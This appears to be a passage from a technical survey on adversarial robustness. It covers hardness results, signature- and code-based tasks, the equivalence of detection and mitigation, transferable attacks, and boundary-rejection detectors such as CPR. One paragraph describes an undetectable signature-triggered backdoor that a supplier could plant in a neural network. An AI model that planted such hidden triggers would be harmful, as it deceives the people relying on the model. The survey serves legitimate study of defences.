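Other results connect computation with robustness without separating detection from correction. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The paper gives evidence against the second by proving that, under fairly broad conditions, if a robust classifier exists, a slow algorithm can learn one from relatively few examples.

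The paper's main result shows that the third explanation is possible. It describes a task that a simple linear classifier solves on clean inputs. A very robust classifier also exists for this task, but any learner that works by statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to achieve even slight robustness. Such a learner requests averages over the data and receives them with a small error, without access to individual examples. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The main exceptions solve linear equations by methods like Gaussian elimination, which is also how one learns the parity-check detector.

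The later paper on pseudorandom generators by Bubeck and colleagues replaced this restricted model of learning with a cryptographic assumption. Degwekar and colleagues point out that its classifier, which uses the secret prime factors, is fast only against a constant number of flips, because it has to try every way of undoing them. Whether the prime factors allow fast correction of more flips is an open problem in computational number theory.

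Degwekar and colleagues repaired this with an error-correcting code. They use a function F with a secret key, whose values look random to anyone without the key. An input in class 0 consists of the bit 0 followed by an encoding of (x, F(x)), and an input in class 1 consists of the bit 1 followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − F(x)). On clean inputs, the first bit reveals the label. Someone with the key can ignore that bit, decode the rest and compare it with F(x), even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key can rely only on the first bit, which the attacker can flip.

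The option to reject does not help in this task, for the same reason as in Bubeck and colleagues' variant with a label-revealing number. Running a good detector with both values of the first bit would reveal the label and so predict F, which no fast algorithm can learn to do. The same reasoning applies when F has no short key and is too complex for any fast algorithm to compute. Degwekar and colleagues use such an F to obtain, without any cryptographic assumption, a task that has no fast robust classifier.

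These examples show that limited computation can be an obstacle to robustness, but detection and correction are hard for the same reason in all of them. The code-based tasks differ because their clean inputs have a structure that is easy to check but hard to restore.

### Limiting the attacker's computation

So far the limit on computation has applied to the defender. Garg and colleagues instead count only the bad points that a polynomial-time attacker can find, and ask whether this helps the defender. Their main construction is the detector mentioned earlier, which rejects inputs with an invalid digital signature. It can be added to any existing task, such as labelling photographs. A signature scheme has a private key, which signs messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Each input is built as follows:

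1. Draw an example x from the original task and create a new pair of keys.
2. Sign x with the private key, then discard that key.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that it survives many flips.
4. Attach the signature and the encoded public key to x.

The detector decodes the public key, checks the signature and, if the signature is valid, gives x to an ordinary, vulnerable classifier. An attacker who cannot forge a signature might try to replace the public key with one whose private key they know. The key is encoded so that replacing it takes more flips than the budget allows. Each input has its own keys because a learner in this setting is supposed to receive only examples, not information about how they were made.

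Against fast attackers, the risk is therefore essentially the original classifier's error rate on clean inputs, even if the attackers can flip a constant fraction of the bits. An attacker with unlimited time can forge signatures, so the detector is barely harder for them to fool than the original classifier. Forging a signature takes only as many extra flips as the signature has bits, and Garg and colleagues use very short signatures.

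The construction also shows that limiting the attacker's computation can make detection possible where correction is impossible, so the factor of two between them no longer holds. Suppose x is a CIFAR-10 image of 24,576 bits, the signature has 512 bits, and the encoded key has a million bits and can still be decoded after 100,000 flips. The detector is then secure against fast attackers who flip up to 100,000 bits. If Theorem 4 held for such attackers, some classifier could correct 50,000 flips. But an attacker can set every bit of the image and signature to zero with at most 25,088 flips, after which nothing in the input depends on the label. No classifier can then recover the label, however long it runs, but the detector still rejects the input.

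Some classifiers must label every input, so Garg and colleagues also give a version without rejection. Each input carries many copies of a signature, which is valid in class 1 and invalid in class 0. The message and public key are encoded to withstand flips. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. Turning a 1 into a 0 would require spoiling every copy, which exceeds the perturbation budget, and turning a 0 into a 1 would require forging a signature, so fast attackers almost never succeed. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge a signature for every input in class 0, which raises the risk to one half. A classifier can therefore benefit from the attacker's computational limits without being able to reject inputs, though this version shows it only for a task designed around signatures.

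Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If a fast attacker does noticeably worse than an unlimited one on some task, and the task's inputs are easy to generate, then it is possible to efficiently generate satisfiable logical formulas that no fast algorithm can solve. A defence of this kind therefore needs NP problems that are hard on typical instances, a stronger requirement than P ≠ NP.

### Where hardness cannot help the defender

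For some tasks, a fast attacker can do nearly as much as an unlimited one. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) consider inputs made of n independent parts, such as n coin tosses. They assume that the classifier is wrong on some constant share of clean inputs, which may be small. Their polynomial-time attack then makes the classifier wrong on almost every input by changing roughly √n of the input's parts. They count the classifier as wrong when it disagrees with the true label of the perturbed input, which may differ from the label of the original.

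A simple case shows why so few changes are enough. Suppose an input is 10,000 coin tosses, and the classifier is wrong whenever there are at least 5,117 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. About 99% of inputs have at least 4,884 heads, so an attacker can turn any of these into an error by changing at most 233 tails to heads. The attacker can see what to do here, but the harder part of the theorem is that a similar attack works when the errors follow no visible pattern, even when someone has used cryptography to hide them. The attacker only needs to query the classifier and the true labelling rule, and to draw fresh examples.

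This does not contradict the other results, because their inputs do not have independent parts. In the random linear code, 500 suitably chosen bits determine the other 500, and in the tasks of Garg and colleagues a signature depends on the message. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly related, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It also measures a perturbation by the number of parts changed, so it does not cover ℓ∞ budgets, where the attacker changes every pixel slightly. However, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody show that a defender cannot rely on cryptography alone and also needs the inputs to have some structure that an attacker would have to forge.

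### Photographs and human vision

Tramèr describes the distributions in these hardness results as "unnatural". People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient natural process must achieve robustness on data such as CIFAR-10. If so, the fact that some artificial tasks require slow computation is only weak evidence that classifying photographs robustly does too.

This reply does not affect the claim that no efficient conversion works in general, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement. The code task is also not entirely artificial. Degwekar and colleagues note that the problem of telling noisy codewords from random strings arose well before anyone connected it with robust classification. The signature tasks are easier to criticize as ad hoc, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that no one had previously proved that hardness could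 help a defender at all.

The reply is more persuasive for photographs, because human vision is good evidence that a fast and fairly robust classifier exists, even though people make some mistakes. A fast corrector at ε is also a fast detector at ε, so both tasks are probably feasible for photographs at the perturbation sizes people tolerate. Random codes are not good evidence that correcting images is intractable.

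But human vision does not show that anyone can learn such a classifier efficiently from labelled images. In the task with hidden sparse checks, a fast robust classifier exists, but no fast learner can find it. The visual system's robustness could depend on something similar that evolution took a very long time to find and that a training set does not reveal. Human vision also gives no method for turning a particular neural detector into a corrector, and implies only that a method designed for photographs could succeed where a general one fails.

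Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that photographs contain anything of this kind. They prove that if a task has a fast robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task would yield one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie much of cryptography. If the task also had some further natural properties, it would yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if image classification yielded cryptography, and suggest that an undiscovered algorithm can efficiently learn robust classifiers for natural tasks. Their proof requires a single fast attacker whose perturbations defeat every efficiently learned classifier. Real attackers usually adapt their perturbations to the classifier they are attacking, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such attackers would also yield cryptography.

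## An efficient equivalence under different definitions

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines detection and correction differently from Tramèr and gives conversions between them that need almost no extra computation or data. The attacker may submit any input, however far from the clean data, but must produce it in polynomial time. The paper's counterpart to correction, called mitigation, is easier than Tramèr's correction because the defence may still refuse to answer.

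### Train, attack, respond

The definitions describe a game between a defender and an attacker. Each task comes with an error oracle, a function h(x, y) that equals 0 if y is a valid answer to the input x, and 1 if it is not. In a classification task, every input has exactly one valid answer. Both players know what kind of task they face, but they can learn about the particular data only by drawing labelled examples. The game has three rounds:

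1. Train. The defender draws examples, trains a model f and publishes it. The defender may also keep some private information.
2. Attack. The attacker studies f, draws some examples and submits a batch x of q inputs.
3. Respond. The defender examines the batch, possibly with the help of the private information and fresh examples, and responds.

Both players run in polynomial time. Gluch and Goldwasser focus mainly on cases where the attack and the response use far fewer examples than training does.

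In defence by detection, the defender returns a single bit b. If b = 1, the whole batch is flagged as suspicious, and if b = 0, the answers of the published model f are kept. In defence by mitigation, the defender returns a flag and a new list of answers y, which may differ from f's.

Let α be the error rate allowed on clean inputs, τ a somewhat higher limit for batches under attack, δ a small probability of failure, and err the share of wrong answers. Both defences have to satisfy two conditions:

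- Correctness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model f has an error rate of at most α on clean inputs.
- Completeness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender does not flag a clean batch.

They differ in the third condition, soundness, which has to hold against every polynomial-time attacker:

Detection: Pr[ err(f(x)) ≤ τ or b = 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

Mitigation: Pr[ err(y) ≤ τ or b = 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ

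These conditions do not include a distance because the error oracle evaluates each input without reference to a clean original. In Tramèr's definitions, a perturbed image keeps the label of the clean image it came from, so they limit the perturbation with a budget so that the attacker cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Here the attacker may make that change, and the correct label becomes "dog".

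The use of batches goes back to a 2020 model by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, in which the learner may abstain on individual inputs. The two models are nearly interchangeable, because a defender can flag a batch if the learner abstains on too many of its inputs, or abstain on every input of a flagged batch. Larger batches make attacks harder, since the defender would notice if an attacker who had found one adversarial example submitted q copies of it. They also make the guarantee less strict. If q = 1, soundness requires the only answer to be right, but in a batch of 1,000 with τ = 7%, an attacker may hide 70 adversarial examples among 930 clean inputs without violating soundness.

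### The lemma for classification

For every classification task, a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by mitigation exists. A mitigator is easy to build from a detector. It returns the answers of f together with the detector's flag, and the two soundness conditions are then identical.

Conversely, we can use a mitigator to build a detector that checks whether f's answers to a batch are reliable. We run f and the mitigator on the batch, and flag it if the mitigator does or if their answers differ on more than a fraction 4α of the inputs, the threshold Gluch and Goldwasser use. With α = 1% and 1,000 inputs, the detector flags the batch if the answers differ on more than 40 inputs.

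Suppose f is wrong on more than 70 inputs, but the batch passes. The lists then differ on at most 40 inputs, so the mitigator gives the same wrong answer as f on more than 30. The probability that a mitigator with a limit of τ = 3% makes that many errors without flagging the batch is at most δ. The new detector is therefore sound with a limit of 7%.

The detector must also accept clean batches. When every input has only one right answer, the lists can differ only where at least one is wrong. A model with a 1% error rate makes about 10 errors in 1,000 clean inputs, and more than 20 only about 0.15% of the time. Soundness limits the mitigator's errors on clean batches too, because an attacker may submit one. If the model and the mitigator each make at most 20 errors on a clean batch, their lists differ on at most 40 inputs and the detector accepts the batch.

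| Batch | Errors by f | Errors by the mitigator | Differing answers | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 | at most 20 | accepts |
| Mild attack | 60 | 20, all shared with f | 40 | accepts |
| Strong attack | 300 | 25 | at least 275 | flags |
| Strong attack that also fools the mitigator | 300 | 280, all shared with f | 20 | accepts |

The batch in the last row violates the mitigator's soundness condition, so a polynomial-time attacker can produce such a batch with probability at most δ.

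### Why the conversion needs no search

The new detector runs f and the mitigator once each, compares 1,000 pairs of labels, and needs no further examples. By contrast, Tramèr's search covers about 10^2931 candidates for a single CIFAR-10 image.

The difference is so large because the lemma guarantees less. The search in Theorem 4 finds an answer for inputs that the detector rejects, while the lemma's mitigator only passes on the detector's flag. The search in Theorem 5 doubles the perturbation budget, which the lemma does not need to do because the mitigator's guarantee already covers every input the attacker can produce. Tramèr's setting also has a conversion that takes little computation, since any robust classifier is already a detector at the same budget.

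The lemma is still not entirely trivial, because its detector has to evaluate a particular public model. The defender cannot always publish the mitigator in place of that model, since the mitigator may depend on private information or on examples drawn after the attack.

For the random linear code from the previous section, the parity-check detector flags every string that is not a codeword and correctly labels the rest, so it is a defence by detection. By the lemma it is also a defence by mitigation, even though it repairs no flipped bits. This kind of mitigation does not require breaking the learning parity with noise assumption, so the lemma is consistent with the argument that a general, efficient version of Theorem 4 would break that assumption.

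The opposite gap, in which a fast classifier could correct inputs that no fast detector could handle, disappears for a different reason. In the example of this gap, an attacker blanked out every copy of a seed, and the classifier answered B although the input came from class A. Under the new definitions, the altered input has its own fixed label. If that label is B, the classifier is right and there is no attack to detect. If it is A, the classifier has made an error without flagging the input, so it is not a valid mitigator.

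Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the same honest party trains the model and runs the defence, which is not the case when someone buys a model from an untrusted supplier. In 2022, Goldwasser and other colleagues described a backdoor that a supplier could plant in any neural network. The backdoor changes the network's answer whenever an input contains a small digital signature, and nobody who can only query the network can detect it. Later work showed how to neutralize backdoors in some regression tasks without detecting them. For example, if the true function f is linear, a buyer can pick a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r) instead of f(x), so that the network never receives the attacker's chosen input. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent in this setting, even for classification.

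### Tasks with many valid answers

The lemma does not extend to generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Suppose a language model and a mitigator each summarise 1,000 news articles. All the summaries may be good, but the two summaries of an article will almost never match word for word. A detector that counts differences would therefore flag every clean batch, so completeness fails. Soundness still holds, because a wrong answer is still wrong when the model and the mitigator both give it.

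Mitigation is still at least as achievable as detection for any kind of task, because a mitigator can return the model's answers along with the detector's flag. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task and prove that a defender can protect it by mitigation but not by detection.

In this task, every input has a level ℓ, and a valid answer is itself an input of level at least ℓ + √ℓ. An input of level ℓ contains a short proof that its maker had ℓ different valid digital signatures, without revealing them. Only the data source can sign, so a player can collect signatures only by drawing examples, each of which reveals at most one. The levels a model can handle therefore depend on how many examples its trainer drew. Level ℓ has probability 2^−ℓ in the data, so a model that fails only at high levels is almost perfect on clean inputs.

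The defence in the 2026 version of the paper works as follows if the trainer draws K = 10,000 examples:

1. The trainer keeps 2,500 signatures and publishes a model containing 50 proofs, for 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 2,500 signatures. The model answers each input with the smallest proof that is large enough.
2. The attacker submits an input of level 1 to the model and feeds each answer back in as the next input. The level rises by 50 each time, and the 50th answer is a valid input of level 2,500.
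3. A valid answer to this input has to prove at least 2,500 + √2,500 = 2,550 signatures. The model contains no such proof, so the attacker has found an adversarial example.
4. The defender draws 400 fresh examples, takes 50 new signatures from them, and answers with a proof of 2,550.

The guarantee covers attackers who draw up to 2,500 examples. They cannot go beyond level 2,500 by adding their own signatures to the trainer's, because the proofs hide the trainer's signatures. So the defender needs only about √K fresh examples to answer any input such an attacker can submit. In this task the mitigator never flags an input, which is more than the lemma requires.

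Publishing the larger proof at the start would not have helped. The attacker would then have obtained an input of level 2,550, which requires a proof of at least 2,601 signatures. Any published model has a highest level, and an attacker can reach it by applying the model repeatedly. The mitigator has the advantage of moving last. It could even draw the 400 extra examples during training, as long as it kept them secret until after the attack.

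A detector could easily spot an input of level 2,500 if the level were visible. To prevent this, the task encrypts half of the clean inputs, and the attacker encrypts the adversarial example too. The encryption is fully homomorphic, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without reading it, but the result is also encrypted. The mitigator can therefore produce an encrypted proof of 2,550 signatures without knowing the input's level. A detector can also test in encrypted form whether f's answer is valid, but it cannot read the result. Comparing f's answer with the mitigator's doesn't help either, because the two also differ on clean inputs.

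The attacker must be able to read more than the defender. Otherwise, the trainer could publish a model that is weak on readable inputs and strong on encrypted ones, and the attacker could not tell where it fails on the encrypted inputs. The construction therefore uses an identity-based scheme, in which any string can serve as a public key. Each encrypted example comes with the decryption key for some other random string. The attacker collects these keys, encrypts queries under the matching strings and reads the model's answers. In the 2026 proof, this takes √K examples, up to a logarithmic factor, although the bound in the original theorem was constant.

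The theorem rules out every defence by detection whose model is trained on K examples, even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of further examples. However, few real generative tasks resemble this one, in which each answer creates a harder question and fresh data gives exactly what the next answer needs. The result shows that no general argument can extend the lemma to generative tasks, but it does not settle which of the two defences is easier for generating summaries or images.

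### Defences and transferable attacks

A defence by mitigation is impossible exactly when some attack works on any model trained with the original examples and still works on any model trained with the additional ones. In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss published a much longer version of the paper that develops this connection. They define a transferable attack as one that produces inputs that every sufficiently small defender often answers wrongly and cannot distinguish from clean inputs. The attacker does not need to know which model it is attacking.

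The idea comes from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2025), in which Gluch, Turan and colleagues proved that every learning task has at least one of a defence, a transferable attack, or a watermark, which in their setting is a hidden backdoor that identifies a model. The 2026 version removes the watermark from the list for two-label classification tasks, provided one side has a quadratic advantage in resources.

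Suppose one side can use circuits with about S logic gates, and the other can use about √S, which is also enough to learn the task. Ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the following then exists:

- a transferable attack of size S against all defenders of size √S, or
- a defence of size S against all attackers of size √S, though the defence also needs the gates to run its own model.

For technical reasons, the theorem guarantees this only for about half of all input lengths. If the learner's error rate is 1%, the transferable attack makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time and changes the share of inputs the defender flags by less than one percentage point. The three-way theorem allowed that share to change by up to 80 percentage points for an attack that succeeded equally often.

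The defence is harder to interpret. For each small attacker, it guarantees that either the model is wrong on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the share of flagged inputs differs from the share on clean data by at least 0.005 percentage points. Noticing a gap that small could take tens of millions of inputs, depending on how often the defence flags clean ones. The definition, unlike completeness in the original game, sets no upper limit on how many clean inputs the defence may flag.

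The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. Each attacker is a circuit that produces an input, and each defender is a circuit that labels the input and can flag it. The defender's score rises with the chance of a correct label and with the difference between its flag rates on attacks and on clean data. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value that both sides can guarantee by choosing randomly among their circuits. A theorem by Lipton and Young shows that a random choice among roughly √S circuits is nearly as good. Each of these circuits has about √S gates, so a single circuit containing all of them has about S gates, which explains the quadratic gap.

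If the value favours the attackers, their near-optimal mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defenders, their mixture becomes a defence in which the defender publishes the learned model and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the defender flags the inputs that the mixture flags. On tails, it flags those on which the mixture's label differs from the model's. The lemma uses the same comparison of labels, which again works only because two different labels cannot both be right.

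Ordinary public-key encryption is enough to build a task with a transferable attack. Each clean input consists of a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and its label is the encrypted bit. A learner only has to copy the visible bit. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another, so the visible bit is wrong half of the time. A defender who cannot decrypt cannot detect the attack and can only guess the label. The same method works on any existing two-label task. Each clean input is given an encrypted 0. The attacker replaces it with an encrypted random bit, and the true label flips if that bit is 1.

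As an example of a task with a defence, suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,000, and the label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. If the largest training example labelled 0 is 499,000 and the smallest labelled 1 is 501,000, the threshold lies between them. The defender flags every number in that gap and knows the label of every other number. It flags about 0.2% of clean inputs, and no attacker can find an unflagged error, even with unlimited computation.

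Gluch and Goldwasser had described Tramèr's theorem as a related but computationally inefficient result. The 2026 version explains why his reduction does not apply to the new definitions. The reduction concerns perturbations of a limited size, attackers with unlimited computation, and the rejection of individual inputs. The new guarantee allows arbitrary inputs, limits the computation of every player, and measures only how often the defence flags inputs on average. Without a limit on perturbation size, Tramèr's construction has no ball to search, and a small difference in average flag rates does not show which inputs to reject.

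### Defences that act after the attack

The 2026 version calls a defence active if it computes its answers after seeing the input. An ordinary defence publishes a model beforehand and must use that model's answers. Active defences are the successors of defence by mitigation, but a flagged input now counts as an error if the defence answers it incorrectly.

For classification, active defences have no fundamental advantage over ordinary ones. Given an active defence, one can publish the original model and use the active defence's answers only to check it. The coin toss described above turns this into an ordinary defence about as large as the training and response phases combined. The guarantees become somewhat weaker, but there can be no large gap between the two kinds of defence.

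The gap does exist for generative tasks, since the signature task has an active defence but no ordinary one. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also construct a task in which the scarce resource is running time instead of data. An input of level ℓ is a certified snapshot of a long computation after ℓ steps, and a valid answer is a snapshot at least √ℓ steps later. Running parts of the computation in parallel can't speed it up much. A model trained with budget S can store snapshots only up to about step S, and an attacker finds this limit by feeding the model's answers back in. The active defence continues the computation from the attacker's snapshot for roughly √S steps. The exact exponent is slightly above one half and depends on how well the computation resists parallel speedup.

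This task has neither an ordinary defence nor a transferable attack at the stated budgets, so the two-way theorem for classification has no counterpart for generative tasks at that resource gap. It is not known whether a counterpart holds at a larger gap, or whether a classification task can lack both the defence and the attack when the advantage is less than quadratic.

The paper relates active defences to experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when given more time to reason. However, its own defences do not reuse the published model at all. They recompute the answer by a separate procedure that comes with a proof, while a language model that reasons for longer provides no such proof.

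### The cryptographic assumptions

The equivalence for classification does not rely on cryptography, so no discovery about codes or lattices can undermine it. The constructions do need assumptions:

| Result | Task | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and mitigation are equivalent | Classification | None |
| A defence or a transferable attack exists | Classification | None |
| Example of a transferable attack | Classification | Public-key encryption |
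| Mitigation succeeds where detection fails | Generative, limited data | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, short zero-knowledge proofs, strongly unforgeable signatures |
| An active defence succeeds where an ordinary one fails | Generative, limited time | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, step-by-step proofs of computation, computations that resist parallel shortcuts |

Public-key encryption is the safest of these assumptions after signatures. The transferable attack by Gluch and colleagues had needed fully homomorphic encryption, which cryptographers believe is a strictly stronger assumption. The generative tasks still need it, and the running-time result also requires that the time per encrypted operation not grow with the length of the computation. Standard schemes achieve this only under the additional assumption that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret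 key under its own public key. The 2026 version assumes a suitable scheme without constructing one.

The security definition of the zero-knowledge proofs, called zk-SNARKs, requires that anyone who produces a valid proof knows the facts behind it, meaning that an efficient procedure could extract them. If a powerful form of program obfuscation exists, this requirement is implausible for provers with arbitrary side information. The signature task needs it to hold only for harmless side information, consisting of fresh signatures and random bits.

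Some of these constructions use encryption schemes based on learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem. These include the identity-based homomorphic scheme by Gentry, Sahai and Waters and Regev's scheme, which the 2026 version gives as its concrete example for the transferable attack. The theorems consider only classical circuits of polynomial size, so an attack on LWE contradicts their assumptions only if it runs in polynomial time on a classical computer. Hu's subexponential algorithm is too slow, and an attack that needed a quantum computer would not contradict them either.

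A polynomial-time classical algorithm for LWE would be more serious. The transferable attack could use an encryption scheme based on factoring instead, but nearly all known fully homomorphic schemes rely on lattices. The generative separations would then lack a known scheme to support them, although they could still be true. Many schemes use lattices with extra structure for speed, but an attacker may be able to exploit that structure, so these schemes are a riskier basis for the constructions than plain LWE.

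## Detectors that approximate the slow search by rejecting inputs near a decision boundary

The detector in Tramèr's Theorem 5 rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Finding such a point is NP-hard in general, but several practical detectors apply the same rule using faster methods. As Marro and Lombardi explain, these methods can wrongly reject or wrongly accept inputs. Certification may fail to prove that no such point exists even when none does, so the detector rejects too many inputs. An attack such as PGD may miss a point that does exist, so the detector accepts too many.

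### Rejecting what a certificate cannot clear

A fast certificate computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold throughout the ball, but skips the case-by-case splitting that makes a full verifier slow. The detector outputs the classifier's label if the bounds prove that the label is constant within ε/2, and otherwise rejects the input. If the classifier is robust on the clean image, certification always fails on a wrongly labelled input within ε of it, so the detector protects against wrong labels as well as an exact search would. The only drawback is that it rejects more clean images.

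Certificates make it fast to convert a classifier into a detector. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Running its certificate on every image gives a detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 39% at 8/255. Tramèr compared this with a detector that Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter designed directly, which achieved a certified 37% at 8/255. Their network has an extra output for abstaining, and the certificate has to prove that every image in the ball gets either the true label or that output.

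On this measure, the direct design did no better than doubling a classifier's radius, but it may have achieved higher clean accuracy. The detector based on Zhang's certificate correctly labels only 39% of clean images. A network with an abstain output can label a clean image correctly and still reject nearby inputs.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave the network several abstain outputs instead of one. Adding the outputs alone led to what they call model degeneracy, so they also added a training term that encourages the network to use every abstain output. Their method achieved a better trade-off between clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy than earlier methods.

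Certified classifiers have also improved. α,β-CROWN could prove the CNN-7 network robust on 35.5% of images at 8/255, which would give a detector with 35.5% robust accuracy at 16/255. This detector would nearly match the accuracy of Sheikholeslami's against perturbations twice as large, but it would depend on the slow verifier.

Randomized smoothing provides a statistical certificate instead of a proof. The defender runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, the most common label would be the same for every input within some radius R, with a confidence the defender chooses. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about private data. Its classifier can abstain when it cannot certify the top label with enough confidence. To follow Theorem 5, it would also have to abstain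 whenever R is less than ε/2.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about abstention, which is that an attack could fail just because the model refused to answer, especially on hard tasks, where smoothing abstains often. Some of its experiments test whether an attacker can reconstruct private data or copy the model, and these therefore require the classifier to always return a label.

### How close attacks come to an exact search

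Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an adversarial attack on every input and flags the input if the attack finds a point within distance r that the model labels differently. A flagged input can go to a person or to a slower, more robust model.

With an exact attack, Counter-Attack stops every change of up to r that alters the classifier's label. If such a change moves x to x̂, then x is a differently labelled input within r of x̂, so the defence flags x̂. This holds even if the classifier is not robust on x. By Theorem 5, the protection extends to 2r if the classifier gives only one label within r of x.

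An attacker with a budget above r needs an input x̂ that has a wrong label and no other label within r, so checking a single candidate takes a search as hard as the defender's. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such an input is Σ₂P-complete, while the defender solves only an NP-hard problem. This reverses the usual case, where training a robust network is harder than attacking it. No defence can widen this gap between complexity classes, because attacking a polynomial-time classifier can be no harder than an NP problem. But the result concerns the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice when the budget is much larger than r.

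The reversed gap depends on the exact search. If the defender instead uses a fixed number of PGD steps, an attacker can check a candidate quickly by running the same steps. Finding a successful input is then an NP problem, as it is for an undefended network.

In the MIPVerify experiment described earlier, Marro and Lombardi also measured how much accuracy a heuristic search loses. They ran seven simple methods on each image: six standard attacks, including PGD, and one that just added random noise. They then compared the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by any of the methods with the solver's exact distance.

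| Settings for the attacks | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the error was smaller than one colour step for more than 98% of the images. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained about 99% of the variation in the true distances, so a defender could correct for the average error by flagging inputs slightly beyond the intended radius. Three well-chosen attacks did nearly as well as all seven in most settings.

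The faster settings took about 8 hours on one desktop computer, or roughly 0.7 seconds per image-network pair. The full experiment, including the exact solver, took about a core-hour per pair.

These results are encouraging, but they come from very small networks and leave out the cases where the solver did not find the exact distance. The heuristics may be less accurate in those cases. More importantly, Marro and Lombardi measured distances from ordinary test images. An attacker would look for an image on which the heuristics overestimate the distance, and a small average error does not rule out such images.

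### Consistent prediction-based rejection

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw (2019) tested an early detector of this kind, an adversarially trained classifier that abstains within a set distance of its decision boundary. It was the baseline for CARL, which learns the classifier and the abstention region together. CARL was more accurate, robust and efficient than the baseline against modified versions of PGD and DeepFool, another gradient-based attack.

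Chen and colleagues studied the boundary rule itself in more detail, under the name consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). On CIFAR-10, their detector works as follows:

1. Record the label y that the network gives to the incoming image.
2. Starting from that image, take 10 PGD steps of 0.001 that lower the network's probability for y, without changing any colour value by more than 0.0055 in total.
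3. Reject the original image if the network gives the final one a different label. Otherwise, output y.

The search radius of 0.0055 is about 1.4/255. Chen and colleagues chose it so that the detector rejects about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. For a budget of 8/255, Theorem 5 would use a radius of 4/255, which is almost three times as large and would reject many more clean images. Even with an exact search, a radius of 1.4/255 guarantees protection at 8/255 only for images on which the classifier is robust at 6.6/255, so the detector loses most of the theorem's twofold advantage.

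Using PGD also removes the guarantee, because the detector accepts a wrongly labelled image whenever the 10 steps fail to find a second label. Chen and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to look for such images. For each wrong label, it searches for an image to which the network gives that label with high confidence, both before and after the detector's PGD steps. The result of those steps has no usable gradient, so the attack uses an approximate one. They combined this attack with several others and counted a defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeded.

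### What rejecting small changes costs

Chen and colleagues' penalty for rejecting small changes, described earlier, applies in full up to a cutoff and not at all beyond it. In another version, called the ramp, the penalty falls gradually with the size r of the change:

penalty for rejection = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With t = 2, rejecting an unperturbed image gives a loss of 1, the same as a wrong label, while rejecting an image perturbed by half the budget gives a loss of 0.25. With t = 4, the loss for the half-budget image falls to about 0.06. For each clean image, the attacker causes either a wrong label or a rejection, whichever gives the larger loss. The total robust loss is the average of these losses.

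One set of measurements is enough to calculate the loss for any such penalty. Let R(a) be the error rate when every rejection of a change up to aε counts as an error. For the ramp,

total robust loss = ∫₀¹ R(a) · t(1 − a)ᵗ⁻¹ da

so a larger t gives more weight to the rejection of very small changes.

The table compares CPR with other detectors. "Free" means that only rejecting a clean image is penalized, so the loss is the robust risk with detection. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The confidence-based detector rejects an image when the network's top probability is low.

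| Detector | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free | CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ramp with t = 2 | CIFAR-10 at 16/255, free | MNIST at 0.4, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR with TRADES | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 | 0.133 |
| CPR with ordinary adversarial training | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.096 |
| Confidence-based, with TRADES | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| Sheikholeslami's certified detector | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
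| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.245 |

At a perturbation bound of 8/255, CPR has a robust accuracy with detection of about 57%, seven points higher than the confidence-based detector with the same kind of network. Penalizing the rejection of slightly perturbed images raises CPR's loss by only about 0.01, but it raises CCAT's loss to almost 1, because an attacker can make CCAT reject nearly any image by changing it slightly.

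CPR's advantage is largest on MNIST at 0.4, where the confidence-based detector fails on every image. Chen and colleagues trained the MNIST network for a budget of 0.3 and used a search radius of 0.1. An exact search with these settings would protect every image on which the network is robust at 0.3 from changes of up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the same protection would require robustness at 14.6/255, but the network was trained for only 8/255. This explains why CPR works at the larger budget on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

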